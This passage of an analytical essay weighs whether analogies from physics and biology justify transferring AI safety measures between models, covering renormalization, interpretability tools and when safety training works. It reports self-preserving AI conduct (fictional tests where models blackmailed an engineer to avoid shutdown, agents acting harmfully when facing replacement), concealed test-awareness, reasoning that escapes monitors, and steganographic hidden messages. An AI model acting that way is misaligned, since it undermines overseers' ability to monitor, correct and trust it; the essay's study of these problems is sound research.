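Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that dumb holes cannot confirm Hawking's prediction either. The experiments may show that anything the theory accurately describes will radiate, but the argument from the laboratory assumes that the theory accurately describes real black holes, which is what physicists want to find out. The Bayesian version assumes less, only that X has some bearing on black holes, but in their view this is still the point in dispute. They compare it to a debate about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that any system organized in the right way is conscious, perhaps even the population of China as a whole, and a dualist gives this view a probability of 1%. If both accept the Bayesian scheme, each conscious human they meet should make the dualist slightly more confident that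 the population of China is conscious. The dualist will reasonably reply that meeting more humans is irrelevant to that question.

A numerical example from Dardashti and colleagues illustrates the worry. They suppose that each successful experiment is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false, and that the truth of X raises the probability of M by 80 percentage points. For a sceptic who gives X a probability of 1%, a success in one medium raises the probability of M by less than one percentage point, but successes in ten different media raise it by 68 points, without any observation of a black hole.

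The calculation leaves out the possibility that short-distance physics makes no difference in ordinary matter but does in gravity. That hypothesis predicts all ten successes as well as X does. The ten media are all made of atoms, so experiments on them only test how atoms behave and can't favour one hypothesis over the other, however many there are. Anyone who counts a safety measure's successes in other fields should likewise ask whether those fields share something that the new one lacks.

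Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that Crowther and colleagues conflate two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if it lists its conclusion among its premises, which is always a fallacy. It is rule-circular if it uses a form of inference to defend that same form of inference. All reasoning from the observed to the unobserved can be accused of rule-circularity, and scientists handle this by supporting one kind of inductive inference with another, independent kind. They add that physicists regard the nuclear reactions in the core of a star as established, even though nobody can go there.

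This refutes the claim that experiments can never teach us about things out of reach. It supports conclusions about black holes less strongly, because physicists can compare the theory of stars' cores with the light and neutrinos that stars emit, whereas no signal from a black hole has yet tested Hawking's theory. Evans and Thébault themselves expect the next generation of experiments to make his prediction well supported, which they distinguish from established.

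Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a middle position that seems the most reasonable. The main theoretical support for X is a result by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, which shows that short-distance physics does not matter if certain conditions hold near the horizon. Unruh and Schützhold call whether those conditions hold for black holes "an open empirical question", and they found exceptions that did not look artificial. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that Dardashti and colleagues were not justified in assuming that X is more likely than not. They would treat a dumb hole as pharmacologists treat a mouse. Because it shares some physical features with the target, a result in one gives limited support for the same result in the other.

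Even those who deny that the experiments confirm anything still value them. Crowther and colleagues think the experiments can reveal unexpected consequences of the theory, and *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) credits them with changing how its author approached particle creation in the early universe. Both uses generate ideas, and neither depends on X.

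Crowther and colleagues argue that the whole difficulty arises because physicists cannot experiment on the target. A pendulum and a certain kind of electrical circuit also obey equations of the same form, but physicists carry results from one to the other without controversy because they can test both. In the simple calculation above, such tests would provide the missing evidence for a shared mechanism. Suppose researchers try five other interventions on both systems, each with a 50% chance of working in either. If every intervention has the same result in both systems, the odds of a shared mechanism double with each test, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.78. A success in the source then raises the probability of success in the target to 0.89 instead of 0.55. A single disagreement would rule out a shared mechanism. Researchers can run tests like these on an existing AI model, but not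 on a more capable one that nobody has built yet. For now, a safety measure meant for that future model, much like Hawking's prediction, cannot be tested on its target.

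## Renormalization applied to neural networks

A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which connect layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Physicists can derive which details of a magnet make no difference to its large-scale behaviour. If developers could do the same for neural networks, they would have a fact that justifies carrying a safety measure from one network to another, perhaps even to a larger one that nobody has built yet.

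Renormalization looks worth trying on neural networks because their loss usually falls along a power law as the number of training examples grows. Power laws also describe matter near a critical point, and many changes to a network's design leave its loss curve, called a scaling law, largely intact. But renormalization averages over short distances first, and the neurons in a layer have no positions, so it isn't obvious what "short" should mean. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) replaces distance with an ordering of what a network can learn, from easy to hard.

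### What a wide network can learn

The analysis starts with a network that has infinitely many neurons in each layer. Training involves chance, so repeating it gives a different network each time. In the infinite limit, the outputs of these networks follow a Gaussian distribution, so together the networks form a Gaussian process. A function called the kernel describes how strongly the outputs for any two inputs vary together.

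The kernel breaks down into modes, patterns across the inputs that add up to the network's output, much as pure tones add up to a musical sound. Each mode *k* has an eigenvalue λₖ, which measures how readily the network produces that pattern. For many real data sets the eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ = 1/*k*^(1+α), up to a constant. After training on *P* examples, the network has learned this fraction of mode *k*:

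λₖ / (λₖ + κ/*P*)

Here κ sets the strength of the random noise in training and of a penalty on large weights. The network has learned half of a mode when λₖ equals κ/*P*, and solving for *k* gives the number of learnable modes:

*k* = (*P*/κ)^(1/(1+α))

If α and κ are both 1, this is the square root of *P*, so 10,000 examples give 100 learnable modes and a million give 1,000. The table shows how gradual the threshold is.

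| Mode | Learned from 10,000 examples | Learned from 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% |

Peraza Coppola and colleagues then apply Wilson's procedure to the modes above the threshold. They remove a thin band of the hardest modes, work out how this changes the equations for the other modes, and rescale the mode numbers to restore the range to its original length. They repeat this until only the learnable modes remain.

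The modes of a real network affect one another, unlike those of an infinitely wide network. The paper represents this interaction with one extra term of strength *U*, which can stand for a finite number of neurons or for a change in the loss function. *U* grows as the procedure removes modes, so it is a relevant detail. However, more data raises the threshold and leaves fewer modes to remove, so the procedure ends sooner and *U* grows less. The paper's universality result is that two networks with different values of *U* may therefore behave differently after training on little data, but both approach the behaviour of the infinitely wide network as the data increase.

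In a fluid, an interaction grows at one definite rate. Modes of a network, however, can interact no matter how far apart they are in the ordering, so the effects of *U* grow at a range of rates, which the paper calls a scaling interval. If α is 1 and the target (the function the network has to learn) falls off at a matching rate, each halving of the range of modes multiplies these effects by 8 to 16.

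One of the paper's simulations shows a small, successful transfer between a system trained on 1,000 examples and one trained on 500. Under the same settings, the system trained on 500 made larger errors. After κ and *U* were changed to the values that the renormalization equations gave for the smaller data set, the errors matched on the modes that both systems share. The equations supplied the adjustment, so nobody had to judge whether the two systems were similar enough.

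### Where language models fall outside the derivation

The differences between networks fade slowly as the amount of data, *P*, grows. The simulations used α = 0.2 and a target exponent, β, of 0.3. For those values, the paper's formulas imply that the largest correction shrinks relative to the loss in proportion to *P*^(−1/6). Ten times as much data reduces it by about a third, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues expect that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

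The derivation also rests on assumptions that large language models do not meet.

| The derivation assumes | A typical large language model |
|---|---|
| very wide layers and weak interactions between modes | has finite layers and develops new features in training |
| squared error as the loss, with a small correction at most | learns from a different loss, based on the probability it gave to the correct next word |
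| noisy training that continues to statistical equilibrium | trains for a limited number of steps, with a different algorithm |
| one fixed task with power-law data | learns to predict text, then goes through further training on instructions and rewards |
| a penalty on weights so strong that training and test errors coincide | may behave differently on new inputs |

A similar derivation applies to the transformer, the design behind most language models, with other quantities in place of width. The most serious restriction is the requirement that interactions be weak. In the infinite limit the kernel stays fixed, so training doesn't produce new features (internal signals for properties of the input, such as the presence of a car in a picture). Yet the paper calls departures from this limit crucial to the power of modern deep learning. Universality therefore holds best where a network learns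 the fewest of the features that safety researchers would like to find. Peraza Coppola and colleagues still expect their qualitative conclusions about the first corrections to carry over to real networks. They checked the power law on a standard collection of small photographs but tested their predictions only on artificial data.

*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) proves that training drives a layer of a neural network towards the same fixed points that renormalizing the data would reach, so both processes extract the same large-scale features. The proof assumes that the data have such a fixed point. Anyone who wanted to apply it to a language model would first have to show that the model's training text has one.

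Other researchers have applied renormalization to experimental results. Some small networks memorize their training examples, then much later and quite suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly, a change called grokking. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons each to add numbers modulo 97, so that 96 + 3 gives 2. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in its effect on the loss, then arranged the neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together. They merged neighbours in pairs and compared the interactions before and after. Treating training time as temperature and the penalty on large weights as a magnetic field, they derived five critical exponents, which agreed within 1 to 10% with direct estimates from the training runs.

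That is good agreement, but it does not show that any detail is irrelevant. The fitted map tracks only two numbers, the average interactions between nearest and next-nearest neighbours. Universality depends on details that shrink at each merging, but both independent ways in which these numbers can vary grow by a factor of about 1.6. The distinction between near and far neurons is also rather weak, since the closest 2.5% of pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest 2.5%.

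de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, use renormalization more loosely. They found that small transformers first fit their training data and then slowly discard unneeded information about it, and they liken this second phase to averaging out detail. They offer this as an analogy that might lead to a theory, which makes it generative.

### A bound on discarded detail

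*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) sets out an agenda for applying renormalization to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. The agenda's goal may be easier to reach than universality. Six of the twelve contributors work at Principles of Intelligence, which Nora Ammann co-founded as PIBBSS.

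The sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool, is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. A longer list gives finer features, so one feature for scientists may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Any list leaves out some of the activity, and current tools give no guarantee about what the omitted part can do.

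Greenspan and colleagues want a method that provides one. Its user would choose an observable *X*, such as the model's performance on a task or a measure of some safety-relevant behaviour, and an error budget ε, the largest change in *X* that the user will accept. The method would rank the model's features by their influence on *X*, discard the least important, and guarantee that

|*X* after any change to the discarded details − *X* before| ≤ ε

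The word "any" makes this hard. Suppose the method discards 10,000 details, each of which can move *X* by at most 0.0001. If their effects are independent and as often positive as negative, they typically add up to about 0.01. If training or an attacker has made them all move *X* in the same direction, they can add up to 1. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is within reach and treat the strict one as the ideal. The difference matters because one of their worries is steganography, in which a model hides a message in words that look random, so the apparent noise carries the message.

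The bound is also only as good as the chosen observable, since a feature that hardly affects next-word prediction may still control whether a model deceives its user. Greenspan and colleagues warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a physics term for details that shrink under averaging but still have a decisive effect at large scale.

They see "no fundamental reason" for networks to have the fixed points that universality requires. They also don't know how close to a fixed point a network would have to be, or whether further training would move it away. A bound could still hold for a single model without any fixed point, but researchers would have to establish it again for the next model.

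Such a check might resemble an experiment by Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a language model's loss by only 2.9%. With an error budget of 3%, most of the activity is therefore irrelevant to the average loss. But the same average increase could come from every prediction getting slightly worse, or from the loss doubling on 2.9% of the text and staying the same elsewhere, and a safety researcher would need to know which.

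### What recurs in separately trained networks

Even without a theory, a monitor built for one model might work in another if both had the same internal features, but the two models would then probably share weaknesses too. The course of learning can recur from one network to another. Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks, each from different random weights and on a different half of the sums, and all 30 passed 99% accuracy on new sums between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

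The evidence about internal features is harder to interpret. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are far more legible than most researchers believed. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, across a 300-fold range of size, and could understand most of what the neurons did at every size. One neuron in a smaller version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular cars. This resembles a change of resolution, as renormalization would suggest, but it also shows a problem with copying a monitor from a small model to a larger one. If the small model had a single neuron for deception and the larger one had several, each for a different kind, the copied monitor might catch only some of them.

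Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. With a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Such a change is clearly a relevant detail for interpreting the network, whatever its effect on the loss curve.

Cammarata also gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B: about 90% of its neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. He presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

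Two models could both have legible neurons, however, and still represent different features. A monitor built to detect a particular feature needs a counterpart of that feature in the new model. Discouragingly, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, whose work Greenspan and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Some of the apparent difference between two models may therefore come from the autoencoders.

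Tools can also create a false impression of similarity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper points out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Before concluding that two trained models share features, researchers should apply the same method to two random networks and see how much those appear to share.

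### From the loss curve to safety

The loss falls along a regular curve from small models to large ones, but the theory of learnable modes gives a reason to doubt that the response to a safety measure will also be regular. Suppose again that α = 1, and that the target's squared strength in mode *k* falls off as 1/*k*³, the matching rate used earlier. With 10,000 examples, all the modes above the 100th together contain about 0.004% of the target's total squared strength. A rule about when to refuse a dangerous request could lie entirely in those modes, and the loss would then be almost the same whether or not the model had learned it.

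The theory also makes identical predictions for training and test error, so it can't describe a network that does well in training and badly on new inputs. In one experiment by de Mello Koch and Ghosh, a transformer learned division modulo 96. Its training error had practically vanished after 5,000 steps and then stayed flat, but its performance on new problems was still changing, and it took about 100,000 steps to generalize. Similarly, some abilities of language models seem to appear abruptly as the models grow, though researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored.

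Recent models provide more direct evidence that a steadily falling loss does not prevent safety problems. One common safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, the safeguard is weaker for the more capable model. Lindsey adds that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good behaviour, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

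### Interpretability without a full account

Lindsey's update, published in December 2026, also announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its aims. The team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency. Anthropic needs to catch bad behaviour during training and deployment, and written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to catch it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside them at the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels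 and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team announced a year before Anthropic's.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked these findings with independent methods.

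This is useful evidence about a particular model, but it lacks the guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and nothing limits how much the activity they omit can affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The two translators also start as copies of the model they describe, so each new model needs a new pair, and someone has to check the descriptions again.

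## Critical periods: from kittens' eyes to the timing of safety training

Developers choose the order in which a neural network sees its training data, and biology gives them a reason to think the order matters. In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damages sight in that eye. Covering it later in life does little or no lasting harm. The interval in which it does lasting harm is called a critical period. Humans have one for vision too. Squints and cataracts not corrected in time leave about one adult in fifty with amblyopia, or reduced sight in one eye. Songbirds have a critical period for learning their song.

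The usual explanation is biochemical. A young brain easily forms and removes connections between neurons, and chemical processes reduce this plasticity as the animal ages. An eye that sends no signals while the visual cortex is plastic loses connections there, and by the time the eye can see again, the brain can no longer rebuild them.

There is strong evidence that artificial networks also have critical periods. This seems to be a reason for developers to teach a model good values early, before the period closes, but only if values depend on such a period. The evidence for that is much weaker, and some experiments from 2026 suggest otherwise.

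### Training on blurred pictures

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated cataracts in neural networks. They trained convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture, to sort the photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. The length of this blurred phase varied, but every network then trained on the sharp originals for another 160 epochs, so all of them had the same amount of training on sharp pictures.

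If the blur continued past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was improving fastest, and little or none when it began much later. The damage follows a similar curve in kittens that lose the use of one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

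The critical period appeared even without a falling learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, as training goes on. Achille and colleagues lowered it by 3% per epoch, so after 60 epochs the adjustments were about a sixth of their original size, which might have been too small for the network to recover. When the rate stayed fixed, the critical period still appeared but lasted longer. It also appeared with a different training algorithm, in a different type of image network, and in a network without convolutions that learned to read handwritten digits. The damage was worse in deeper networks.

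The kind of disturbance also mattered. Pictures of pure noise did less damage than blurred ones, probably because the network learns nothing from noise but learns from blur that pictures have no fine detail. Similarly, animals raised in the dark are less affected than animals raised in the light with one eye covered. The network soon recovered from training on upside-down pictures or shuffled class labels, with no lasting damage. Adult humans can also adapt to an inverted view of the world.

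To see what had changed inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured its Fisher information, which shows how much the output depends on each weight. Changing a weight by a small amount δ changes the output roughly in proportion to *F* × δ², where *F* is the Fisher information of that weight. A weight with a low *F* has little effect on the output, so the total across all weights measures how strongly the network is connected. The total rose steeply in early training, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving, and sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Networks trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on their middle layers, while those trained on blurred pictures relied on higher layers. If the sharp pictures came too late, the middle layers stayed underdeveloped.

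### Two pathways and one feature

The similarity between the kittens' curve and the network's hints at a common cause, but the first is measured in days and the second in epochs. Many systems learn quickly at first and then slow down, so similar curves could easily have different causes. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto therefore derived the effect from equations in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023).

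The model is a deep linear network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, without the nonlinear step of an ordinary network, so the whole course of training can be calculated. The input passes through two pathways, A and B, which stand for the two eyes. Each pathway is a chain of *D* matrices, and the network adds the outputs of the two pathways.

The task breaks down into separate features, and each feature has a strength *S* that the network has to reproduce. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that the two pathways contribute to one feature. If all the matrices in a pathway start out equally strong, the equations of Kleinman and colleagues reduce to

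d*a*/d*t* ∝ *a*^(2 − 2/*D*) × (*S* − *a* − *b*)

The equation for *b* is the same, with *b*^(2 − 2/*D*) in front. The bracketed term is the remaining error, which drives learning in both pathways. The factor in front makes a pathway's growth depend on how much it has already learned. With one matrix per pathway, the exponent is 0 and a head start doesn't speed up growth. With two matrices, the exponent is 1, so a pathway ten times stronger grows ten times faster. The exponent approaches 2 as the pathways get deeper.

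Blocking pathway B early in training freezes its weights while A keeps learning. When B reopens, it grows more slowly than A, and the error that drives its learning is already shrinking. Suppose that *S* is 10, and that when the block ends *a* has reached 1 while *b* is still 0.01. The equations then give these final contributions:

| Matrices in each pathway | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
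| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.014 |

By then no error remains, so B learns nothing more however long training continues. A late block has no effect because the two pathways have already learned the feature together, so nothing is left to learn while B is frozen.

Kleinman and colleagues checked this by training a network with four matrices per pathway and blocking pathway B for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, pathway A learned every feature. When it began at epoch 400, the pathways had already shared the strongest features, which a network learns first, and A took over only the four weakest. A block starting at epoch 750 changed almost nothing. Networks with ordinary nonlinear layers behaved similarly.

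The model also reproduces the result of an experiment that the biologist R. W. Guillery published in 1972. He closed one of an animal's eyes and damaged a small region of the retina in the open one. The closed eye later gained vision, but only in the part of the visual field that the damaged region normally covers. Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently disabled one feature in pathway A. After the block, B learned only that feature. The equations also suggest why covering both of a kitten's eyes does less harm than covering one, since neither pathway can learn before the other when both are frozen.

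The derivation is much better evidence than a pair of matching curves. It needs only depth and two inputs that compete to explain the same data, which both the visual system and the artificial network have. It also gives the right result for Guillery's lesion, an intervention that tests the competition directly. In Norton's terms, the competition is a good candidate for a warranting fact. It falls short of universality in the physicists' sense, because nobody has shown which of the other differences between brains and networks are irrelevant. The derivation also doesn't rule out biochemistry as a second cause in kittens. That hardly matters for AI, because the experiments and the derivation apply to networks directly.

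The derivation can't show lasting damage to performance, though, because the complete network in the two-pathway model always ends up with the same output, and a block only changes which pathway produces it. To study such damage, Kleinman and colleagues used another task, filling in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table. A table's complexity is its rank, the number of independent patterns that add up to it. The researchers trained networks first on a table of rank 10 and then on one of rank 5.

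When 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible, a long enough first stage permanently worsened the network's predictions of the rest. The damage was greater in deeper networks, and a network with a single matrix showed none. When 3,000 or 4,000 were visible, the first stage had no lasting effect. Starting with a simpler table, of rank 2, also did no harm. In this model, early training therefore has a lasting effect if the network is deep, the early task teaches it something unhelpful, and the later data are too sparse to correct it.

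### Does a model's character have a critical period?

Language models are deep, and their early training data can have lasting effects. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that training first on a different kind of data left models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights worse at predicting the English text that came later. The amount of data grew with model size, so none of the models had the capacity to learn everything.

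Predicting English is very different from having good values, however, and the original experiments give a reason to doubt that the effect extends to values. Blurring the pictures changed their low-level statistics and did lasting damage, while shuffling the labels did no lasting damage. A model that learns to refuse a dangerous request after training on text has taught it what the request means is arguably learning a new label for something it already recognises. If so, a network could still learn values late in training.

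Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of safety training directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Pretraining is the long first stage when a language model learns to predict text. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The safety data were harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs, they also tagged harmful text. They introduced these data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth group only on safe text throughout.

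With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% generally produced the safest models, both before and after the models learned to follow instructions. Before they learned to follow instructions, the models that saw only safe text were the least safe. Even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety, so Sam and colleagues then trained the models further on school mathematics. Safety held up best in the models with a start at around 20%.

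A method called SafeBeam worked best with models that started at the beginning. It writes ten continuations of a text in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful tag. It depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and a model has longer to learn that link if the tag is there from the start. Models that started at the beginning also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their internal activity. Yet even with SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% were better at resisting an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

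The effect of timing is partly mixed up with the effect of the amount of safety data. A model that starts safety training at 0% of the run can see safety data throughout all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% has only 240 billion left. As Sam and colleagues point out, the models that saw the most safety data were not consistently the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the results. The comparison with kittens has a more serious problem, which is that the models that started late spent their early training on safe text. The counterpart of a kitten with a covered eye would be a model that spent its early training on bad examples.

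Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to that. They suspected that models learn how an AI should behave from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. One model learned from the ordinary text and another from text without most discussions of AI. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

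The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not like those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

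| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining data affect these choices, and adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, but the good examples did not have to come early. Tice and colleagues gave another model good examples only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as many. All the models then went through the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model that saw good examples only at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. Before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect, perhaps because they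 were the last thing the model had learned.

The bad examples are even harder to reconcile with a critical period. A model that saw them throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than one trained on ordinary text. In a model that saw them only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training. Covering a kitten's eye has the opposite pattern, causing lasting damage early in life but little later on.

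Pretraining was too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat their runs with different random starting weights, so a difference of two percentage points may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and which leading companies use heavily. Still, neither study supports a general rule that safety data should come first.

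### How much later training can change

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models also suggests that a model's character can still change after pretraining. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this behaviour. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

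They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests, and brought the rate close to zero. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, although nothing in the training put the AI itself in a dilemma. In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

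None of this work compares the same data at an early and a late stage, so it can't show that late training is better, but it does show that a few million well-chosen tokens can change behaviour widely in a model that has finished pretraining. The effects of late training can also fail to generalize. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did. Lindsey's complaint that alignment training often generalizes poorly, published seven months after this work, suggests that the problem persists.

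Early data still matter in another way, because pretraining seems to provide a default that applies wherever later training has left a gap. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail occurred because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation, with tools and a dramatic plot, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably including science fiction. In one of the tests, it behaved worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This default differs from a closed critical period because a developer can still replace it by filling the gap.

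The order of training also matters for a reason unrelated to lost plasticity. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed them to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics, so the earlier documents had determined how each model generalized from the same examples.

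Li and colleagues used the method on a more serious problem, harmful actions by AI agents that are about to be replaced. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining why an AI should not put its own survival first, then on examples of good conduct. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much.

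This resembles the table-filling task more than the kitten experiments. A few examples about cheese are compatible with many different values, just as a sparse table is compatible with many ways of filling the gaps, and in both cases the earlier training determines which one the model learns. In the table-filling task, more data removed the effect of the first stage. Similarly, when Li and colleagues gave one of the larger models many more examples that included written reasoning, the version trained without the documents almost caught up. But both versions were then close to zero misbehaviour, so the test could not have detected much difference. The comparison suggests that explanatory documents should come before the examples they explain and are most useful where examples are scarce, but it gives no reason to put them at the start of pretraining.

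### From easy text to hard

Another idea from child development is to order the training text from easy to hard, an approach called curriculum learning. Adults speak simply to small children, who learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, so a model trained this way might also learn more from each word. But this argument lacks a prior association, because the simple speech may not be the reason children learn efficiently.

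Children's own experience may also be less clearly ordered than people assume. Güven, Rogers and Van Der Goot (2025), in *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, studied CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children, and found no strong differences in syntax between age groups. Some of the curricula they tried helped models with reading tasks, but most of the improvement came from leaving out text whose syntax they could not classify, rather than from the order of the text.

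The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, has tested the idea many times. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person hears while growing up, or 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for the fourth edition, describes the aim as bringing insights from cognitive science into models that learn from less data, which makes the challenge a generative use of the analogy.

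*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that one curriculum method brought a significant improvement in the challenge's first edition, but the most consistent gains came from changes to the models' architecture, training objective and data preparation. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in the third edition, but the best entries again used other methods. One winner hid words from the model and trained it to predict them, concentrating on the words it predicted least well. The review *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (September 2026) concludes that ordering text by hand does not consistently help.

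Basing the order on the model itself works better. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by how much each one influenced the model's predictions. This beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and up to 4.6 for another. The paper suggests that the success may have more to do with training dynamics than with any resemblance to a child's development.

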